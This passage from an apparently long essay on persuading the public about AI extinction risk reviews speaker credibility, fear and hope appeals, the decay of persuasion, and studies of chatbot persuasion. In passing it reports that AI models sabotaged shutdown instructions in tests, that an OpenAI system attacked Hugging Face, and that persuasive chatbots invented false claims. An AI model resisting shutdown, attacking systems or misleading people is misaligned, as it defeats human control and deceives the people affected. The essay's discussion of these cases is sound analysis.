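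Former employees have sometimes given up a great deal. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such a sacrifice is strong evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong. The retired engineer should tell viewers when they left the company, whether they still own shares in it, and whether they saw the tests or only read about them.

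### Two readings of a company leader's warning

The heads of AI companies have the worst reputation of all these speakers. In September, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in them, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup found that trust is also low for businesses more broadly, with just 27% trusting them to use AI responsibly. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a poll that asked people aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, but only 35% trusted him to act responsibly on AI, and 69% said they didn't trust Sam Altman of OpenAI.

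Yet most people don't dismiss these leaders' warnings as advertising. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a September poll for Politico in which 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, though some of the rest may have been unsure. Landymore's conclusion that the public is "buying" what the leaders say goes too far, because people can fear AI for other reasons.

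Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that Musk's warnings resonated with many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the danger. People can believe a warning and still want someone other than the speaker to handle the risk.

People can read a company leader's warning as an admission against interest, because saying the company's product could kill everyone invites regulation and may frighten customers. They can also read it as self-promotion. Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion: the warnings might advertise how powerful the product is, distract people from present harms, or help large companies obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors (regulatory capture).

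Alexander calls all three "clearly false". He points out that Dario Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that many researchers with no company to promote are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. That is higher than the 5% median in the 2023 survey.

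This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, since a person who sincerely fears AI may also prefer rules that suit his company. His two recent appeals illustrate the difficulty. In September 2026, he asked the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, which supports the view that he is sincere. The rules would also burden Anthropic, but they might burden a smaller rival more.

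Anyone who discounts warnings about AI because the speaker has money in it should discount reassurances for the same reason. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), but he is an AI investor himself, as Toscano and Stone mention. LeCun, who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Any company leader who warns about AI will also be asked, "Then why are you racing to build it?", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the obvious response. A campaign should hear the leader's answer before agreeing to appear with them. Engagious found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did little to convince conservatives, which is another reason for caution with that audience.

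Company leaders are most useful when they admit something that others can check. OpenAI's statement that its own system had attacked Hugging Face was embarrassing, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. An audience can believe that admission without trusting OpenAI's forecasts or its views on regulation.

### Politicians, clergy and people already harmed

Politicians are poorly placed to persuade Americans that AI is dangerous. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the public has little confidence in either party to manage AI. A politician's support can also act as a party cue, attracting one side and putting off the other.

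Political leaders have authority over what their governments will do. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. When he says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement, he is describing a decision his own government can carry out. His opinion adds little to the scientific evidence about whether people could lose control.

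Clergy have no special knowledge of AI either, but they don't need it to ask whether a 5% risk of catastrophe is acceptable or what people owe to future generations. Their congregations already know them and may never watch a video about AI safety. The popularity of the Pope's sentence suggests that many voters welcome moral language about AI, though it doesn't show that they want to hear it from a priest. A minister could invite a researcher to describe the shutdown tests.

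People whom AI has already harmed can describe what happened to them better than anyone else, but that experience may not make them more convincing on scientific questions. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* found that an author's academic expertise affected how credible readers thought a science text was, but personal experience did not. A mother whose son confided in a chatbot before his suicide can explain what it wrote to him and what she wishes the company had done. If a campaign also asks her to warn about extinction, it exposes her to questions she can't answer about a subject she may not care about.

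### Matching the speaker to the audience

A campaign should start with the claim, because the speaker needs to know whether it is true. It can then look for someone who does and whom the audience has no strong reason to distrust. These are some combinations of claim and speaker to try.

| Audience | Speaker | What the speaker can vouch for | Question to prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know little about AI | University researcher who tests AI models | What the tests found | Who pays for your research? |
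| Conservatives | Retired military officer with experience of cyberattacks | How the Hugging Face attack compares with attacks by people | Do you understand how AI works? |
| A congregation | Its own minister, together with a researcher | Why the risk raises moral questions | Why is this the church's business? |
| Parents at a school | Parent with first-hand experience of harm from a chatbot | What happened in their family | How do you know the chatbot was to blame? |
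| Business executives | Current or former AI company employee | What the company found and how it responded | Do you own shares in the company? |

These are guesses based on the evidence above, since no published experiment seems to have compared such speakers on AI risk. The general could be no more persuasive than the professor, even with conservatives.

Some poor choices are obvious before any test. A campaign needs a different speaker or script if the speaker couldn't defend the claims in an interview, won't reveal a financial interest, or has recently said the opposite in public. Celebrities can also distract from the message. If viewers of a video featuring Musk can describe his character but not the shutdown tests, he has drawn attention to himself without teaching them about AI risk.

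Testing for a small difference between two good speakers is rarely worth the money, since detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,000 people per group. With 400 per group, a small organisation could find out whether one speaker is much easier to understand or much more likely to lose viewers. If the test finds neither difference, it should choose whoever knows the subject better, because that person will make fewer mistakes when the audience asks questions.

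## Choosing between fear and hope

Any honest account of extinction risk will frighten some people, and campaigners disagree about whether that helps. Some think only fear gets people to act. Others expect frightened audiences to stop listening, so they would rather offer hope. Experiments on health and climate messages give some support to both sides, and the effect of fear seems to depend largely on whether the audience also hears about a response that could work.

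### How frightening messages work

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat. Psychologists often explain its effects with the extended parallel process model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* applies to vaccines. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

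When people think they have a workable response to a threat, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Frightened people who see no useful response try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the threat is exaggerated. Some become hostile toward the speaker, a reaction the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*.

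Suppose the engineer's video about shutdown tests frightens two viewers equally. One thinks that inspectors could catch dangerous models and that her representative reads letters, so she writes one. The other thinks AI companies will do as they please, so the easiest way for him to feel better is to dismiss the engineer as a crank.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The table shows average effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined, converted to percentage points in the same way as for the 97% climate message.

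| Fear appeals | Standardised effect | Rough equivalent in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 11 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 17 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 8 |
| Asking for a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 17 |
| Asking for a repeated act, such as exercise | 0.21 | 8 |
| Stressing how bad the threat is and that it could affect the audience | 0.39 | 15 |
| Stressing only how bad it is | 0.23 | 9 |

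On average, fear appeals worked even without an efficacy statement, although some versions of the model predict that they will backfire. Adding an efficacy statement can still make a large difference. In one of the larger experiments, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect on 277 people who heard little about efficacy, and an effect of 0.81 on 278 people who heard more. Most other comparisons in the table are between separate experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

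In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did slightly worse than moderately frightening ones, by 0.05. The plausible range runs from 0.34 worse to 0.24 better, so extra fear could help or hurt, but a film-maker has no good reason to add sirens to the engineer's video.

Psychologists still disagree about how well fear appeals work, partly because they disagree about what counts as working. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally good effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured what people did, and there the fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

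These results are an uncertain guide to AI risk. More than half of the samples in the meta-analysis were university students, and about four in five samples concerned health. The 13 samples on the environment or society had an average effect of 0.24, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.45. A smoker can also remove much of the danger by quitting, whereas no one person can remove the risk from AI. Listeners have to believe that many people acting together could change what companies and governments do, and that it is worth joining them, a belief called collective efficacy.

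That is harder to believe, and a single letter to a politician has only a tiny chance of changing anything. But writing one is a single act, and requests for single acts did better in the meta-analysis. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). For an AI campaign, that could mean showing people how to find their representative and what to ask for.

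### Whether thoughts of death drive people away

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction came last in their ranking partly because it involves death. They argue that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets attention but triggers defences that lead most people to dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with such a message.

They base this on terror management theory, which holds that people need ways to cope with knowing that they will die. *When You Become a Superman* describes two defences. While people are consciously thinking about death, they try to push the thought away or tell themselves that death is far off. Once death has left their attention, they defend their self-esteem and their culture's values, which make their lives seem to have lasting meaning.

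Most of the well-known experiments test the second defence. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard design. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a delay, they rate an essay that praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that thinking about death will make people favour the patriotic essay.

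For years the evidence looked strong, and in 2010 Burke and colleagues put the average effect at 0.82. But attempts to repeat the experiments have often failed. Treger and colleagues report several failures, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. Many Labs 4, the largest test of the essay experiment, covered more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories and found an average effect of 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects* also lists it as a failure. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data in many different ways in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

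A related prediction is that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* and found an average effect of 0.34. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish successful studies, their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

The theory still has defenders, and one psychologist who has criticised it for decades says his own laboratory has replicated its effects more than a dozen times. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife et al., 2025) tested one basic part of the theory with 3,447 people across 22 laboratories in 11 countries. It confirmed that a reminder of death brings thoughts of death to mind, particularly straight afterwards.

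The failed experiments provide little evidence about the first defence, pushing death out of mind, which is the one that would make viewers stop the engineer's video. Research on fear appeals is more relevant, because 89 of the 248 samples received messages that used the word "death". Effects measured the same day averaged 0.16 for these messages and 0.34 for the rest. After more than two weeks, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. But the messages also differed in topic and in what they asked people to do, and those that mentioned death still persuaded people on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions that terror management theory makes about such messages and found support for none of them.

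Trippenbach and colleagues themselves mention *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. They think it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and could easily imagine ruined cities. Those memories may explain why the film felt real, but it should still have failed if thoughts of death reliably drove audiences away. Explaining how AI could kill people might therefore improve an extinction message more than avoiding the word "death" would.

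### Two large experiments on climate change

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group saw "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change, and a control group read a passage of literature.

The gloomy messages raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points. The post was about cutting emissions by eating less meat and dairy, so frightened people were more willing to share practical advice, not just bad news. No approach changed the other attitudes nearly as much. The largest gains were 2.3 points for belief in climate change and 2.6 for policy support, both on 100-point scales.

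Participants could then earn real trees for a planting charity by picking out numbers on a screen. Each page they finished earned one tree, up to eight. People who had seen the gloomy messages earned fewer trees than the control group. The same messages also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that descriptions of disaster may have made planting a few trees feel pointless, which would fit the extended parallel process model. Participants may instead have run out of patience, because the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest and the tree task always came last. However, some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time. Whichever explanation is right, a campaign that judges its videos by how often people share them could easily overestimate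 the effect of fear.

Planting trees is something people do individually, while most AI campaigns want collective action. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 short interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured three kinds of climate advocacy:

- **Public advocacy** included signing up for a newsletter, sharing a video, and promising to talk about climate change or attend a march.
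- **Political advocacy** included signing a petition, backing politicians who support climate action, and writing a letter that the researchers then sent to the participant's representative.
- **Financial advocacy** meant giving to environmental organisations and promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuel projects.

Promises may be a poor measure of what people will do. In the control group, which saw no message, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 22% signed up for a newsletter and 19% said they had signed the petition.

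The most consistently successful intervention described how a campaign group, the Sunrise Movement, had helped get climate policies into a major US law. It also told participants that taking action could make them happier and bring them closer to other people. On scales from 0 to 100, it raised public advocacy by 10 points and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up experiments suggested that a stronger belief that action can be effective explained most of these increases, although neither part of the intervention worked as well alone.

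Another intervention combined fear with possible solutions. Participants read about rising seas, droughts and heatwaves, and that the poor would suffer most, and were asked whether climate action would make the world fairer. This was less effective, but the two texts differed in so many ways that comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hope versus fear.

Other results show that describing a threat can work. A text about pollution spoiling America's "pure" and "sacred" landscapes raised financial advocacy by 6 points, the largest increase, and was one of the few to influence Republicans. A text that presented climate change as a danger to the American way of life, and protecting the environment as patriotic, increased letter writing the most, from 41% to about 47%. Both texts described a threat to something the audience already valued and could help defend. Making Americans feel guilty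 about their country's past emissions had no effect on any kind of advocacy.

Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues found no remaining differences between the groups, but only about a quarter of participants answered the follow-up, so they could have missed lasting effects. Participants also did less of the actions that came later in the survey, which is a good reason for a campaign to make its most important request first.

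### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

The closest experiment on AI comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

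The fear article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low. The mixed article had a smaller effect, and the hope article had the smallest.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. It therefore doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does.

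It does suggest why both might work. Readers who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hope article aroused less fear, but readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would be effective. This is what the extended parallel process model would predict. But the student randomised only the articles, so the links from feelings and beliefs to support for regulation are as uncertain as the later steps of the gateway belief model.

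The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article increased support most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. People who hear that researchers are making good progress have less reason to want one. Campaigners who want to offer hope therefore have to be careful about what they make people hopeful about. Hearing that experts are dealing with the problem is reassuring, but it doesn't give the audience a reason to think its help is needed.

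The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read and talk about AI risk. The student warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm predictions. The dissertation also used only one article of each kind, so another writer's hopeful article might do better or worse. Its main outcomes did not include what readers learned.

### Offering a response that could work

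The engineer's video could describe the shutdown tests plainly and then turn to a response, ending with one specific request:

> In controlled tests, some advanced AI models have sabotaged instructions to shut down. Nobody can guarantee that more powerful models won't do this outside a test, but independent inspectors could catch some dangerous models before companies release them. Please ask your representative to support inspections. You can edit and send the short letter below.

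The inspectors are a response that might work, and the letter is a way for viewers to take part. If the campaign has already helped to pass a law, the engineer should mention it, since a real success was part of the best intervention in the climate experiment. Nobody has tested this wording. To find out whether the response helps, a group could show half its test audience a version that stops after the second sentence.

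The campaign also needs to give a reason for its request. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that people tend to prefer low-impact actions, such as recycling, to high-impact actions, such as flying less. Someone worried about losing control of AI might delete a chatbot from her phone and feel that she has done her part. The campaign should tell her why it thinks writing a letter would do more.

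The hardest case is a threat with no proven remedy. Nobody knows how to guarantee control of AI systems far more capable than people, so promising that a particular law will keep everyone safe gives false hope. But a partial response can still be worth supporting. Early in an epidemic, health officials can ask people to get tested even if there is no vaccine. An AI campaign can likewise ask for inspections or more safety research if it explains which part of the problem these would address and what would remain unsolved.

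Some speakers think inspections would achieve almost nothing and that only a halt to AI development would prevent extinction. They should ask for a halt, even if it seems less achievable. Recommending inspections just to make the audience feel better would reassure people with a measure the speaker doesn't believe in.

Leaving people without any way to respond also has a downside. In a survey of 418 people in Britain, those who felt fear about climate change were more likely to support climate policies, while those who felt dread were less likely to. The survey can't show that dread reduced their support, but it is another reason not to treat all frightened people as potential campaigners.

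### When it is fair to frighten people

Some public health researchers object on ethical grounds to deliberately evoking fear to change people's behaviour, as *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes. The objection is strongest when the speaker cares only about whether fear works. But fear is a normal reaction to learning about a serious danger, and a speaker who described a possible threat to everyone's life in a routine tone would mislead the audience about how serious it was.

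Fear is apt when it responds to the evidence for a danger and is roughly in proportion to it. One way to recognise manipulation is to ask whether the same technique would frighten people just as much if the danger didn't exist. Ominous music and clips from *The Terminator* would alarm viewers even if no AI model had ever sabotaged a shutdown instruction, whereas a clear account of such sabotage frightens people only because it happened.

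It is harder to judge how much fear is proportionate when respected scientists' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand. A speaker who puts the risk at 20% can honestly say that she is frightened and explain why, but she should leave the audience free to be less afraid than she is. Opponents may still call her warning "Project Fear", as Leave campaigners did with the Treasury's warnings about Brexit, but that label doesn't show whether a warning is true.

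Vivid true stories can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories of present-day harm, such as a teenager's suicide after he confided in a chatbot. They do so partly because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that this heuristic can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but still recommend the stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign can fairly tell the teenager's story to show that a product failed. If the campaign benefits from people overestimating how often such deaths happen, it should correct them or say that nobody knows the number.

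The same standard applies to hope. A company that plays cheerful music over a promise that its safety team has everything under control is also trying to produce a feeling that the evidence doesn't support.

A campaign can test its video by asking viewers who found it frightening what they are afraid of. If they describe an AI system that resists correction, their fear is at least about the problem the engineer described. If they describe robots that hate people, the video needs changing, even if those viewers are the most eager to sign the letter.

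## Making understanding last through repetition and conversation

A viewer may finish the engineer's video knowing what happened in the shutdown tests and remember little of it a month later. Most persuasion experiments can't detect this, because researchers question participants right after the message. Researchers who question the same people again later usually find that more than half of the effect has gone.

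### How much remains after a month

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to change their minds. In the first of the study's three experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in a national election, and found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

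These rates are close to the 38% left after five weeks in the experiment on college fees. In that experiment, the effect of the teacher's video was as lasting as the chatbot's, so there is little reason to assume that people keep an opinion longer because they reached it in conversation. Some effects, such as those of early campaign contact, disappear entirely.

A single follow-up can't show how an effect will continue to fade. Suppose a 10-point effect shrinks to 4 points after a month. If it keeps fading at the same rate, 1.6 points will remain after two months and about 0.6 after three. If most of the loss came in the first few days, perhaps 4 points will remain after three months, and much of that might still be there a year later. A campaign preparing for a vote three months away needs to know which pattern is closer to the truth, so its test should include at least two follow-ups.

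### What repetition adds

Campaigns usually respond to decay by repeating the message. Suppose the engineer's video raises support for an off-switch law by 3 points, a third of any effect remains a month later, and the campaign shows the video to the same people every month. Support is 3 points higher after the first showing, 1 + 3 = 4 points higher after the second, and 4.3 points higher after the third. It levels off at

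3 / (1 − ⅓) = 4.5 points

after each showing, and sinks to 1.5 points just before the next. A campaign that cares only about a vote on a known date could show the video once, just beforehand. It would get two-thirds of the effect for a twelfth of the cost of a year of showings.

Even this calculation probably overstates the effect of repetition, because it assumes that the tenth showing works as well as the first. British voters barely responded to arguments against the EU that they had heard for decades.

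There is little direct evidence on how much each repetition adds. The climate campaign with conservative speakers sent people about seven videos each, but no group received only one for comparison. Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot and six weeks of political advertisements on Facebook had little or no measurable effect.

Psychologists have found that repetition also makes both true and false statements seem truer. A campaign that keeps repeating "a 10% chance by 2030" will make people more likely to believe that figure, even if it is wrong.

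Repeated messages probably improve understanding more if each one adds something. The engineer's first video could show what the models did, the second how researchers set up the tests, and the third what would have to go wrong for the same behaviour to hurt anyone outside a laboratory. Viewers would hear the main result three times and have a reason to keep watching.

### Remembering a fact and keeping an attitude

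One viewer can stay worried about AI long after forgetting the shutdown tests, while another can remember the tests well but return to her earlier opinion of the off-switch law. A follow-up survey that measures only attitudes would count the first viewer as a success and the second as a failure, even though the second understands more.

Remembering the reasons for a worry matters because the evidence will change. Suppose researchers learn to train models not to sabotage shutdown instructions. A viewer who remembers that she was worried because models did this in tests can worry less, or ask whether the new method works outside the laboratory. If she remembers only the worry, she won't see how the news relates to it.

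Persuasion researchers rarely test whether understanding lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they had learned from the chatbot, but people judge their own knowledge of AI poorly. The best evidence on lasting knowledge comes from studies of climate messages, in which corrections to people's estimates of scientific agreement were still detectable days or weeks later. But such an estimate is a single percentage, which is probably easier to remember than an explanation of how people could lose control of an AI system.

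A campaign can find out whether viewers still understand the tests a month later by asking them to explain these in their own words, before any question reminds them of the video.

### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from door-to-door conversations in Florida. In December 2014, Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners who supported the law feared a backlash. Broockman and Kalla tested whether the campaigners could reduce prejudice by talking with people for about ten minutes.

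Broockman and Kalla first invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey that seemed unrelated to the campaign, and 1,825 took it. They then randomly assigned each household to a visit from canvassers who would talk about either transgender people or recycling. Because both groups received a visit, they could compare the people who came to the door in each group, 501 in all.

The canvassers asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and suggested that transgender people have similar experiences. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voters' minds.

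The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a survey scale called a feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The people who had talked about transgender people were still more accepting in follow-ups at three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

Support for the law seemed unchanged at first. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so from the third follow-up they included a definition in the question. Support then differed between the two groups by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. After that, they showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had disappeared and the gap was 0.30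 points.

A test of the engineer's video could miss a real effect in the same way if the follow-up asks about "third-party evaluations" and half the respondents don't know what those are.

The result has limits. Fewer than 3% of the invited voters took the first survey, and people who answer surveys may be unusually willing to talk to strangers. The later results for the law only just reached statistical significance, by a lenient test. Prejudice against a group of people also differs from a belief about technology. Voters can draw on their own memories to imagine how someone else feels, but not to imagine how an AI system might escape from a test environment.

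*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of such a conversation matter. Trained canvassers held video calls of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about immigrants without legal status. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about one such immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judging. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects lasted for the five weeks of the study. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

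This counts against one explanation of the Miami result, that opinions last when people have had to think hard about them. A volunteer explaining AI risk should still listen, to learn what the other person has misunderstood. But she also needs something worth telling them, such as a careful account of the Hugging Face attack.

### Chatbots that answer a person's own arguments

Few volunteers know enough to answer every objection on the spot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo discuss a conspiracy theory that each participant believed and present evidence against it. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and lasted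 an average of 8.4 minutes, according to Neuroscience News.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end at about 64, less sure but still inclined to believe. Participants also became less likely to believe conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not mentioned.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and colleagues had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging their code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the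 results in two independent experiments. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses and the same reduction of about 20%, so the finding seems to have survived the errors.

A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the chatbot conversation on 1,297 people, and most versions reduced belief. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the chatbot's replies.

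A chatbot can also argue for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated those promoting the theory as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theory, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

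### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and told the models to use one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the chatbot to imitate the kind of conversation used in Miami worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive, though a person might do it better.

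Tailoring the argument to the individual, using details such as age, party and existing opinions, added less than half a point on average.

The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Average chatbot tested | Chatbot built for maximum persuasion |
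|---|---|---|
| Persuasion effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

The second chatbot is about 70% more persuasive and makes more than seven times as many false claims. Newer models were not always more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 got a larger share of its claims wrong than GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

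The false claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more errors did not persuade better. A model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of solid evidence and makes up the rest. In principle, a chatbot could be just as persuasive with accurate claims, if it had enough of them.

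The election experiments also suggest that facts help persuade people. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) reviews experiments by Lin and colleagues with more than 5,800 people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and another 500 before a local ballot measure. Chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. They moved opinions on issues by roughly 10 points but opinions of candidates by several points less, with the weakest effects in the United States. In all three countries, they made more false claims when arguing for the political right. Two other researchers quoted in Nature Asia (2025) point out that the chatbots made such errors even when explicitly told to be truthful.

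A more recent study casts doubt on the rule that more facts mean more persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven newer models the same fact-heavy instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, and found no overall benefit across 19,145 people. The instructions seemed to help Anthropic's Claude slightly, but they cut the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11. Conversations full of sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Those that suggested a specific action, such as calling a representative, were associated with larger changes in opinion, possibly because the chatbots suggested actions to people who already seemed to agree.

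Chen, Kalla and Le also found that conversations in which the chatbot admitted uncertainty or trade-offs were associated with smaller changes. A chatbot trained only to persuade may therefore leave out the disagreement among experts.

A group that wants a chatbot to explain AI risk should therefore judge it on accuracy first. The group would deserve ridicule if it warned about unreliable AI while its own chatbot invented statistics. To reduce that risk, it could restrict the chatbot to a set of checked documents, tell it to say when it doesn't know, and have people read a random sample of conversations every week.

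### Whether conversation beats one good message

Not everyone finds that conversation helps. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments on a total of 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and one about whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

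- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the participant
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and let participants find their own reasons to change

For the tailored message, Argyle and colleagues gave the model the participant's background and views but told it not to mention the background openly. The messages and conversations generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest.

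Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points in conversation and by 6.9 points with a 200-word message, so conversation was about 50% more effective. This can be reconciled with the finding of Argyle and colleagues, who could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If a single message moves opinion by 3 points, a 50% advantage is only 1.5 points. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, while those in the British experiments averaged nine minutes.

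In the results on both motivational interviewing and listening, encouraging people to talk and reflect did little unless they also heard something new. This is a reason for a small organisation to write one clear explanation before paying for a chatbot. If the explanation doesn't work as a page of text, a conversation based on it is unlikely to do much better.

All these conversations were also far shorter than a course or a friendship. Argyle and colleagues note that repeated contact might have a larger effect, but their experiments didn't test this possibility.

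### An evening at Harvard

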